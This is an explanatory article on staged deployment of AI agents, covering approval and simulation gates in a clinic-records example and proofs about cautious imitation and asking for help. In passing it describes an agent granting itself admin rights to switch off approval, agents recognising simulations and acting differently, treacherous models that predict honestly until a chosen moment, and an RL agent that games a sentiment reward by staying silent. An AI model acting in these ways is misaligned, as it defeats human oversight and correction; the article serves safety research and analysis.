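# Staged deployment of AI actions: human agreement or simulation before consequential steps

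## The two ways of staging an AI system's actions

Staged deployment means letting an AI system act one step at a time, with a check before any step that could do serious damage. The system may be a program with access to a company's servers, a robot learning to walk, or a car. Without staging, its owners switch it on and correct mistakes as they appear. Proposals for staging use one of two kinds of check. In the first, the system's choice must agree with what a human would choose. In the second, the action runs first in a simulation and goes ahead only if the simulated result looks safe.

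The main reason to stage an AI system's actions is that a check beforehand, though it takes time and attention, can prevent harm that nobody could reverse afterward. Checked actions also leave a record of how the system behaves, which its owners can use to decide what to trust it with next.

### A records agent in a clinic

Suppose a clinic installs a language model to run its patient records. The model can read files, send appointment reminders, merge duplicate records, delete records and change staff members' access rights to files. It is an agent because it takes these actions rather than only writing text for a person to read. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written for companies by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives no agreed definition of "agent". It instead lists common features, chiefly some independence in planning, deciding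 and acting over several steps towards a goal set by the user.

The clinic's records manager is the agent's supervisor, the person whose judgement the system has to match. Other authors call this person a mentor, demonstrator or overseer. A gate is a check that a proposed action must pass before it happens. It belongs in the software around the model, which Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Externalization in LLM Agents*. Telling the model in its instructions to ask first is much weaker. IMDA advises companies to enforce approval at the system level where they can, because an agent may bypass or lose track of an instruction.

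A gate can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. In an invented example, the agent proposes 1,000 deletions in a year, 10 of which would destroy something the clinic needs. The gate blocks 8 of those 10, along with 40 of the 990 harmless ones. The 2 harmful deletions that get through are missed harms, and the 40 harmless ones it blocks are false alarms. This gate is fairly good, yet the manager reviewing the 48 blocked deletions finds that the agent was right five times out of six. A missed-harm rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a gate that blocked every action would miss no harms but would be useless.

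### Which actions need a gate

Proposals usually require human agreement or simulation only before the actions that matter most, here called higher-order actions. Hardly any would require it every time an agent reads a file. The term "higher-order" has no standard meaning, and neither do the alternatives "consequential", "high-stakes" and "irreversible". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists how an agent could reliably identify its consequential actions as an open question.

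An action can be judged by three tests: whether anyone can undo it, how far its effects reach, and whether it changes what the agent can do afterwards. The tests give the following results for the clinic agent's five powers.

| Action | Can the clinic undo it? | Whom does it reach? | Effect on later options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Nothing to undo | One patient | None |
| Send a reminder | No | One patient | Almost none |
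| Merge two records | With effort, if someone notices soon | One patient, or two if the match is wrong | New notes accumulate in the merged file |
| Delete a record | Only from a backup | One patient and the staff treating them | Destroys evidence of the mistake |
| Change access rights | Yes, in seconds | Possibly every patient | Can widen the agent's own powers |

The tests conflict over reminders and access rights. Nobody can unsend a message, so IMDA groups sending communications with making payments and permanently deleting data, all of which should wait for human approval. A change to access rights can be reversed with one click. If the clinic considered only reversibility, it would require approval for reminders and let the agent grant access freely, which is backwards. An agent that gives its own account administrator rights may be able to turn off the approval requirement, and the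 change can be undone only if somebody notices it and still has the right to reverse it.

Published rules can have this gap. A formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent stop and ask a human if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The list's examples are sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. A change of access rights costs little, is likely to succeed and is easy to reverse, so the agent would make it without asking unless someone had added it to the list. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions, as reversible, and an agent's commands to a chemical process as irreversible. Calling a commit reversible seems right for the commit itself, but less so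 when it triggers an automatic release to customers.

Dayos, a software company that IMDA uses as a case study, scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it. It put password resets and "access requests" in the lowest tier, which the agent handles without an engineer, and "permission modifications" in the highest, which the agent does not handle. A clinic that copied the scheme would have to decide whether a receptionist's request to open psychiatric notes is an access request or a permission modification.

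The cautious course is to treat an action as higher-order if it is hard to undo, has wide effects, or changes what the system can do next, with any one of these three tests being sufficient. Reminders then count as higher-order, which is inconvenient, but the clinic can use a simple approval step for them, such as approving a whole day's batch at once.

### One deletion, two gates

Julie and Jeanne Moreau are twins who live at the same address, and each has a record under the name "J. Moreau". Jeanne's has had no entries for four years because she has been healthy. The agent finds the two records, sees that the address and date of birth match, concludes that Jeanne's is a duplicate, and issues a command to delete it.

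With an agreement gate, the harness holds the command until it can compare it with a human judgement. The simplest way to get that judgement is a query, which is a request for the supervisor's decision in this case. The manager might see the proposal and click yes or no, as in the approval prompts of coding tools. Or she might look at both records without knowing what the agent recommends, and the harness would compare the two answers. This takes more of her time, but she cannot simply go along with the agent. A third option saves her most of the work by using a program trained on her past decisions to predict her answer, and sending her the query only when the prediction is uncertain. Some experiments train such a program on a supervisor's vetoes. Whichever version the clinic uses, the harness runs the command only if it matches the manager's actual or predicted judgement. If the manager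 reads the first names, she refuses, Jeanne's record survives, and the refusal becomes another training example for the predictor.

The main worry is that a person may agree to an action that is wrong. A manager who is tired, or who has only the agent's summary to go on, may make the same mistake as the agent and let the action go ahead. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made adds only a veneer of human oversight to an automated process.

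With a simulation gate, the harness first runs the same deletion command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the records system with dummy pharmacy and laboratory links. It then simulates, say, a week of appointments and prescriptions, and compares the outcome with a second copy in which the record still exists. Finally, it applies a safety rule, for instance that no appointment, prescription or test result may point to a missing file. If the rule holds, the harness repeats the deletion on the real system. Where no one can copy the environment, as with a busy street, the harness replaces the sandbox with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from the action.

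Jeanne fares worse here because she has no appointments or prescriptions, so nothing breaks in the simulated week and the gate opens. The harm comes two years later, when she has an infection and no one can see that she is allergic to penicillin. A longer simulation or a rule that compared first names might have caught the problem, but someone would have had to think of that beforehand. False alarms happen just as easily. If the copy was made last night and a patient cancelled an appointment this morning, the gate will block a valid deletion to protect the cancelled visit.

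A simulation may leave out the thing that matters. A capable agent may also recognise the simulation and behave differently inside it.

### An action, a type of action, a whole model

When a company says that humans check its agent, it may mean one of three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

Staging may mean that each action is subject to a check, as the Moreau deletion was. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual variants of human checks: approval before every potentially consequential action, review of results before the agent commits them or continues, and a halt only when a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or low confidence.

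It may mean that a type of action meets a gate until the agent has done well enough, after which the gate comes off. Moving a system to a stage where it may do more without a check is promotion, and the reverse is demotion. The most explicit version comes from Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, a proposal from the company Pheo. Their agent holds a separate rank for each skill. It begins by only observing, then writes drafts in a sandbox while a person reviews all of them, then produces work that a person must approve before it has outside effects, and at last acts alone under monitoring. After the observing stage, which ends on a person's say-so, promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window of consecutive work that a human had to correct:

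ρ(W) = corrected outputs in W / all outputs in W

The rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier and below a fixed ceiling. If an automatic quality scorer exists, a set proportion of the outputs must pass it. A human must then authorise the promotion on the record. Demotion happens automatically when the rate rises above a second threshold or the inputs become too unfamiliar.

Suppose the clinic's agent needed 9, 7, 4 and 2 corrections in successive windows of 100 merges, and the ceiling is 3 per cent. The agent now qualifies to merge records by itself if the manager signs, but not to delete them. Read literally, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections, since its correction rate could not fall below zero. Weber and Taneja raise the more serious problem that few corrections may mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. They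 recommend occasionally inserting test items to check whether the reviewer is still paying attention. Demotion suits merges much better than deletions because it responds to errors that have already happened, and after promotion no one would review the first bad deletion before it took effect.

Third, a company may mean that somebody tested the whole system before release. The test could be a set of tasks or a silent trial, common in medicine and driving, in which the system makes decisions on live cases but nobody acts on them. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. A new tool can invalidate the certificate. If the clinic's supplier had obtained one before adding the delete command, it would have to apply again. Even a valid certificate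 covers only the agent's general behaviour and doesn't assess Jeanne Moreau's case.

### Where the idea came from

Both gates have an ancestor in Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first posted in 2014; the two-stage design in it goes back to a paper of his from 2012. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, saw a circular problem. Learning what humans value takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows what humans value. His answer was to split the agent in two. The first-stage agent observes people and picks the model of the world that best explains what it has seen:

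λ(h) = the model q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here h is the history of observations, P(h | q) is the probability of that history if model q is true, and ρ(q) is the probability of q before any evidence. This observer only reports its model. But learning requires seeing the results of actions, so Hibbard added many limited surrogate agents that act in its place, each of which talks to one person and not to the other surrogates. He also gave a short proof that the observer can't gain by misreporting, because its score depends only on the model and on past observations.

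The second-stage agent acts, and it rates each possible future by averaging the scores, between 0 and 1, that the modelled people give it. This resembles requiring a learned supervisor's agreement before the agent acts, but in Hibbard's design the modelled judgements set the agent's goal and do not veto particular actions.

Hibbard's chapter on testing describes something closer to a simulation gate, applied to a whole agent. Designers would run a candidate agent inside the learned model of the world and look at the futures it steers towards. Hibbard thought that an agent that worked out it was in a test might try to bribe the people watching. He therefore wanted the agent's goal to refer only to the simulated world, and the run to finish before anyone looked at it.

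Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from the agent's capability. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user. As an operator, the clinic's manager would merge records herself and call on the agent for help. As a collaborator, she would divide the list with it. As a consultant, she would give opinions while the agent planned and did the work. As an approver, she would hear from the agent only when it was stuck, needed a password or was about to take a consequential action. As an observer, she could read the logs and press an emergency stop. Requiring her agreement before higher-order actions makes her an approver.

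By 2026, moving through such levels in order had become standard advice. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) compares it to the development of self-driving cars, with human intervention decreasing as agents prove consistent and predictable. In May of that year, researchers, companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore and published a consensus that included ten principles for managing agents. According to the principle on human oversight, people cannot approve every step of a long task, so they should make decisions at set points chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers may relax the approval requirements only after an agent has demonstrated reliability, but the principle gives no figure for how much reliability is enough.

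## Proofs about acting only when all plausible models of the supervisor agree

An agreement gate saves the supervisor's time if a program can predict her answers, but a wrong prediction may let a harmful action through. Several mathematical results address this danger with a program that keeps many models of the supervisor, lets the system act when the models agree, and asks her when they don't.

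### A supervisor who follows a fixed rule

Suppose the clinic's manager decides by a fixed rule whether two records are duplicates. The program is given only the three tests the rule may use: same first name, same date of birth and same address. She either requires or ignores each test, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules, one of which is hers. The program applies every remaining rule to each pair of records. If the results all match, the agent acts on the result. Otherwise, the program asks the manager and eliminates every rule whose result differs from her answer.

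The program never crosses out the manager's true rule, so every unanimous verdict matches hers and the agent never makes a mistake. The agent also asks her at most seven times. It asks only when the remaining rules disagree, so each answer removes at least one wrong rule, and after seven removals only one rule is left. By the same reasoning, N hypotheses need at most N − 1 queries.

The actual number of queries depends on which cases turn up. The Moreau twins share a date of birth and an address but not a first name, which splits the eight rules four against four, so the manager's answer removes half of them. Three queries of that kind would identify her rule. But if she requires all three tests and the first pair of records fails all of them, seven rules reject the match and only the rule with no requirements accepts it, so her answer removes just one. Later pairs can arrive in an order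 that removes one rule at a time, until she has answered all seven queries.

Li and colleagues formalised this kind of learning in 2008 as "knows what it knows". As *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes it, the learner may decline to predict, but every prediction it makes must be correct. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) treats it as the first formal framework for learners that may abstain while learning. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the N − 1 argument and notes the main practical drawback, which is that the program has to store every surviving hypothesis. With 30 tests instead of three, the clinic's program would start with more than a billion rules.

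Majority voting needs far fewer queries than unanimity but allows some errors. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) shows that a wrong majority vote eliminates at least half of the hypotheses, so a learner with 1,024 of them makes at most 10 errors on yes-or-no questions. A learner that requires unanimity makes no errors but may need 1,023 queries. Ten errors would be acceptable for a spam filter, but if an agent deletes medical records, each error could erase a patient's only note of an allergy. In 2010, Sayedi and colleagues worked out a compromise that allows the learner a fixed number of errors.

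### A supervisor who is not consistent

Real supervisors don't follow fixed rules. The manager may approve a borderline merge on Tuesday and refuse a similar one on Friday. A single refusal doesn't disprove a model that gave approval an 80 per cent chance, so the program can no longer rule models out and has to weight them by how well they have predicted her decisions.

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends the guarantee to K probabilistic models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction the learner makes has an error of at most ε, and the learner abstains at most on the order of (K/ε²) · ln(K/δ) times. This learner sees the true outcome at every step, even when it abstains, whereas a deployed agent sees the supervisor's decision only when it queries her.

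Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved results for this harder setting in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They also dropped an assumption shared by earlier proofs about imitation, that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a learner driver got a new car after every crash. Their program, the imitator, tries to act as the supervisor would. It learns continually and has only one attempt.

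The imitator starts with a possibly infinite list of models of the supervisor. Each model π assigns a probability to every action a after every history h, and has a prior weight w(π). The weights sum to 1. The imitator then repeats four operations.

It first updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the steps k at which the supervisor chose the action:

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) · ∏ π(aₖ | history before k)

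Next it picks the models to take seriously, the top set. It ranks the models by their updated weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and admits the n-th if

wₙ ≥ α · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A smaller α admits more models and makes the imitator more cautious. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and an α of 0.05, the first three models get in. The fourth would need a weight of at least 0.05.

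Then, for each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

P(imitator itself does a) = min π(a | h), over the models π in the top set

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator spends the remainder, θ, on queries:

θ = 1 − Σ min π(a | h), summed over all actions

Suppose the three models in the top set assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to the manager merging the records, and the remaining probability to her leaving them alone. The imitator takes the lowest probability for each action, so it merges the records with probability 0.6, leaves them alone with probability 0.1, and asks the manager with the remaining probability of 0.3. If even one model in the top set assigns zero probability to her deleting a certain record, the imitator won't delete it by itself.

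The safety argument rests on one inequality. As long as the true model of the supervisor is in the top set, the minimum can't exceed her own probability of taking the action. Adding the cases in which the imitator asks and she takes the action herself gives

P(a happens) ≤ (1 + θ) · P(supervisor does a)

The upper limit on the imitator's probability of taking an action is nearly double the supervisor's own probability while the imitator still asks her about almost everything, and it falls towards her probability as queries become rare. If she would never take an action, the imitator's probability of taking it is therefore zero.

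### The theorems

Write w* for the prior weight of the true supervisor model and |A| for the number of possible actions. The theorem on limited querying is

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w* + 12)

where the sum runs over all time steps, forever. A sum of infinitely many terms can be finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so queries become rarer and rarer. They need not stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would still send some 2,000 queries in its first million steps. The cube comes from the scarcity of data: Cohen and colleagues first bound the squared disagreement between models when the learner sees every decision, and seeing a decision only with probability θ contributes the third factor.

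The next theorem concerns the condition on which everything else depends:

P(the true model is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w*

If α is a thousandth of w*, the chance that the true model of the supervisor ever drops out of the plausible set is at most one in a thousand. A companion theorem shows that the imitator's action probabilities converge to the supervisor's as long as the true model remains in the set.

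The last theorem is about dangerous events, which may result from a long series of actions. Let B be an event within the first t steps that would have had probability p if the supervisor had acted throughout, and let s stand for the right-hand side of the querying bound. Then the probability that B happens under the imitator, with the truth in the top set all along, is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³

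This bound goes to zero as p does, but only as fast as a power of a logarithm. The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that the world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A clinic breaks this condition if its nurses double-check merges by the agent but not merges by the manager, though the extra checking is hardly harmful.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

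Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee there chooses restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions about whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a look that suits Instagram. Clients like variety, so each wants a "yes" to each question with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four questions give 12 unknown probabilities, and so 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. Someone who always wants a Michelin star therefore leaves after one restaurant without one.

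With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the employee about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. That is 1.5 per cent of the steps, but this figure slightly understates how often the imitator needs help, because in five steps out of eight no client requests anything and all models agree on doing nothing. The imitator referred about 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 actual requests to the employee.

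One decision at step 1,000 shows how cautious the rule is. The best-supported model assigned a probability of 0.22 to one combination of answers for the second client. Another model, with a weight of about one in four million, assigned it 0.11. The imitator used 0.11 because that model was still in the top set.

The querying bound gives a very different picture of the same example. There are 17 actions, namely the 16 combinations of answers and doing nothing. If all the models start with equal weight, w* is 1/531,441, and the bound is

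17 × (10¹⁴)³ × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰

No value of θ exceeds 1, so the sum of the cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 whatever the program does, and a limit of 2 × 10⁵⁰ adds no information. With a larger α of 10⁻⁸, the bound would still be about 2 × 10³², and the truth would have up to a 0.5 per cent chance of dropping out of the top set. The theorem on dangerous events is no more useful with these values, because its bound falls below 1 only if p is smaller than e to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹, which is far too improbable to be of practical concern.

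One guarantee still holds at this scale. The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ × 531,441, so the chance of failure is at most about five in a billion. With at least that same probability, the imitator never takes an action that the employee would never take, so it never sends a client who insists on Michelin stars to a restaurant without one. This is arguably the most useful part of the result for staged deployment, since a sensible supervisor would never take many higher-order actions. The proof gives no useful figure for how often the imitator will ask, or for harms that the supervisor herself occasionally causes.

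Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on α and w* is a weakness and don't know whether a better proof exists. They suggest starting with an unbroken run of queries, after which the true model will usually have a much larger weight. That fails if most of the models behave almost identically during the run.

### When the premises fail

The proofs assume that one of the models matches the true supervisor. In the clinic example, suppose the manager also refuses to delete any record that contains an allergy, a test that none of the eight rules includes. All eight are then wrong, and they all allow the deletion of a duplicate that matches on name, birth date and address but holds the only note of a penicillin allergy. The program deletes the record without asking the manager, so it gets no answer that could reveal the missing test. A long record of unanimous decisions can't reveal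 it either, because all the models share the error.

In theory, a long enough list avoids the problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest using all programs that run in linear time and giving shorter programs more weight. But they call the assumption infeasible in many real settings, since some mismatch between a model and a person will always remain. They think a close approximation in the list would plausibly be good enough, but they haven't proved it.

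The designer must also choose α well below w*, which nobody knows, and Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on estimating it. In the online discussion described below, Koen Holtman constructed an example of what a poor choice could do. His example has 10¹⁰ models with equal weights, one of them true. All the others predict the supervisor's actions perfectly until the same moment, when each predicts an action that would kill her. Until then, the evidence can't distinguish them from the true model. If α is 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, picked arbitrarily from the 10 billion, and the true one is almost certainly not among them. If α is 10⁻¹¹, the top set holds all 10 billion, including the true model, whose disagreement blocks the action. But each tenfold cut in α makes the querying bound a thousand times larger.

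Restricting the list to linear-time programs makes the imitator computable in principle, but running it would still take far more computation than a clinic could manage.

Finally, the imitator is only as safe as the person it imitates. If the manager approves one bad deletion in a hundred, a perfect imitator does too. The theorems compare the imitator with the supervisor and include no measure of whether outcomes are good or bad.

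### The 2021 dispute about "inner alignment"

In February 2021 Cohen presented the result on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The inner alignment problem arises because training keeps whichever model predicts best, and one candidate may have goals of its own. Such a model would predict accurately so that training keeps it, then make a false prediction when that would best serve its goals. Cohen's remedy was to use the top set. When the deceptive model's prediction departs from the true model's, the minimum across the set drops and the supervisor receives a query.

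The safety researcher Evan Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the trained model an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that the Bayesian part was the procedure that selects among models, and that some of those models could well be treacherous. Hubinger then replaced his objection with a narrower one. The proof needs many models that can contradict one another, but gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, produces only the one that is easiest to find. Vlad Mikulik added that training a group of networks might not help, because networks that come from similar training may share their errors. Cohen agreed, and limited the claim to a solution "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning)". These concerns are the form of the missing-truth objection most relevant to current AI systems.

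Another long exchange, under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, was about the number of queries. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case with N decisions and N models of a perfectly consistent supervisor, only one of them correct. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophe. On each of the others, a single wrong model recommends against the correct action. In every case one model disagrees with all the rest, and the program can't tell whether it is the correct one, so it has to query every time. With models like these, the number of queries must grow in proportion to 1/w*. Christiano put the weight of a correct model of a human at probably less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

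Cohen conceded the example and added that the proven bound was even worse, but he thought the situation preposterous in practice. He argued that most wrong models of a person are wrong about nearly everything, so early answers would eliminate at least half of them at a time. Only then would the program face competent treacherous models, which would tend to strike at the same few important moments, and a single query would expose all the models striking at that moment. Christiano replied that a competent treacherous model would avoid moments when a query was almost certain and wait for one when a query was less likely. His reply seems strategically right to me, though neither of them formalised it.

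Vanessa Kosoy, who had proved related results, sketched a rule that needs fewer queries when the supervisor is consistent and every decision is a yes or a no. It assumes that the true model has a weight of at least δ and that all treacherous models together weigh at most ε. The program acts whenever the total weight behind one answer exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε. The treacherous models weigh too little to create that lead, so the honest models alone would have given the same answer. The number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

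Christiano accepted the sketch but thought the ratio ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If the shortest treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the shortest honest one, a prior that favours short programs gives it 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program containing another program isn't always longer than the one it contains, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. The thread didn't settle this, and it is probably the most important open question about the method, because the ratio determines whether a supervisor could ever answer all the queries.

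Kosoy also noted that a treacherous model might do harm through the physical side effects of running it, without making any false predictions, and Cohen agreed that this was worth noting. A gate on the program's output would not catch this kind of harm.

### An agent that may outperform its mentor

Another commenter, Adam Shimi, complained that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates, so developers with a more capable alternative would have a strong reason to abandon it. An earlier design, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), avoids that limit. Its agent pursues rewards and can hand a decision to a human mentor.

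This agent keeps models of the world as well as models of the mentor. It takes the most probable world models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95 per cent, and then chooses the plan whose worst result among those models is best:

best plan = the π that maximises the minimum of V(π, ν), over the world models ν in that set

Here V is the plan's expected reward if ν is true. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random according to its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor decides if the result beats the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case figure is zero.

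Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of asking goes to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any class of events up to a chosen complexity, the designer can set β and the list of world models so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, no such event happens unless the mentor causes it first. The designer doesn't have to list the events in advance, which is an advantage over the hand-written lists of irreversible actions that many current agents use.

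Precedent is a crude standard, though. If nobody at the clinic has ever deleted a record that contains an allergy, the agent almost certainly won't be the first. But once the manager deletes one, perhaps properly because it was a true duplicate, the guarantee no longer covers the next deletion. The theorem also requires the list of models to include the true world, which is a stronger requirement than including one supervisor. Cohen and Hutter accept that they can't ensure the agent's calculations are feasible in general.

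### Limits on a fine-tuned language model

Developers of language models use a weaker form of agreement with human behaviour. They first train a base model to predict human-written text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for straying from the base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new model's text gives, on average, that it came from the new model rather than the base model. Developers hope that a model close to an imitation of people won't do anything that people would never do.

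Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that this hope can fail even if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator averages over all its models of people, and each of these models has a twin in the average. The twin makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and from then on predicts whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Describing the twin takes only a little more code, so it has a fixed share of the original's weight, and past data cannot reduce that share because both models fit the data equally well. Once the event occurs, the trained agent can follow the twin's behaviour for a penalty of at most about the length of the extra code. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

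An experiment tested part of this argument. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by a small language model. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base model. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. Ten nats are enough to adopt a behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model.

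The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message usually drew an empty reply, which scored as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and many such exchanges fit into one conversation. Most of the divergence from the base model came at the start, since after a few silences the base model also predicted more silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agents 89 per cent. Agents in longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence were at least as silent, so a low average divergence per word does not rule out this behaviour.

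The experiment supports the claim that a trained agent can adopt a simple behaviour to which the base model gives some probability, even one that hardly any real teacher would show. However, the teacher's silence was not a catastrophe, and no unprecedented event triggered it.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator from the 2022 paper. The imitator is never more likely than the trusted person to take a given action, provided that her true model is in the top set, so an agent that stays within a KL limit of the imitator also stays within the same limit of the person. If she would never take an action, no finite limit lets the agent take it. With this change, the agent may have no permissible action and have to ask for help, and it may also forgo some of the benefits of exceeding human ability.

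They couldn't test the remedy because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator for a language model. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the top set, much as in robot learners that ask for help when their networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible unless someone can show that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

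## Proofs about how often a system must ask for help

The cautious imitator queries the supervisor when its plausible models of her disagree, and the proofs about it give no useful bound on how often that happens. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that instead asks when a case is unlike those the supervisor has already decided. The paper's theorems give rates for both the number of queries and the risk of catastrophe, so one can work out how much supervision the guarantee would require.

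### Small risks that multiply

At each of T steps, the agent sees a case and either picks an action or queries the supervisor, who shows it the action she would take. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. A catastrophe here is any harm that nobody can repair, so deleting the only note of a patient's allergy could count. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

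P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

If each merge by the clinic's agent has a 99.99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of 10,000 merges without a catastrophe is only 37 per cent. This agent would still do well by the usual standard in learning theory, which is that the average loss per step should shrink towards zero. Plaut and colleagues set a stricter goal. They define regret as the supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. They want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

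The agent never observes the payoffs. A clinic may find out that a merge harmed someone, but not how likely the harm was, so the supervisor's answers are the agent's only feedback. To apply them to new cases, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization:

| μ(x, her action in x) − μ(x, her action in x′) | ≤ L · distance between x and x′

The left side is the difference in safety, when both are taken in case x, between the action she chooses for x and the one she chose for x′. The constant L limits how quickly that difference can grow as the cases become less alike. For example, if she merged two records whose addresses differed by a typing error, merging another pair with a similar error is probably safe too.

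How the program measures distance matters a lot. The Moreau twins' records look almost like duplicates, but merging them would be dangerous, so a usable measure has to place a pair of records with different first names far from a pair with the same first name. The agent needs to know the distance to the nearest relevant earlier case, but it doesn't need to know L.

### Why a few queries are not enough in general

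Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with local generalization, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of its steps can face a setting in which its regret approaches 1. In that setting, the supervisor is perfectly safe, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In their construction, each case is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. They divide the interval into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about which action is safe in any other.

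With a million steps, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and an L of 1, the queries reach at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000, the agent can only guess, so it chooses the risky action on about 450,000 steps, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per step. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

This works only with the right number of sections. If there were as many sections as steps, each risk would be so small that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have about a 78 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent might ask for help in every section. Whenever the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent fails for some number of sections between the two.

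### Following a learned policy and asking about unfamiliar cases

A real supervisor's decisions are unlikely to flip 10,000 times along a single scale. The positive theorem excludes supervisors whose decisions do by assuming that the supervisor's rule belongs to a known class of limited flexibility. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as T grows. The theorem requires the VC dimension to stay finite and the cases not to cluster too tightly. If an adversary picks the cases one by one, the theorem requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

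The agent runs a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that keeps a weight for each candidate rule. With a small fixed probability, it asks the supervisor what to do and lowers the weight of the rules that disagree with her. Otherwise it draws a rule according to the weights and notes the action that rule recommends. Before acting, it looks through the unfamiliar cases it has already asked her about for the nearest one in which she took that action. If none is close enough, it asks her about the new case.

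Hedge limits how often the agent's choice differs from the supervisor's, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each difference can add. The total added risk is at most about the number of differences times L times the permitted distance. Reducing that distance makes the agent safer, but the agent then has to ask for help more often.

The familiarity check might also help with the missing allergy test that made the clinic's eight rules fail. If the distance takes allergy notes into account, and the manager has never deleted a record with one, the agent will ask her first.

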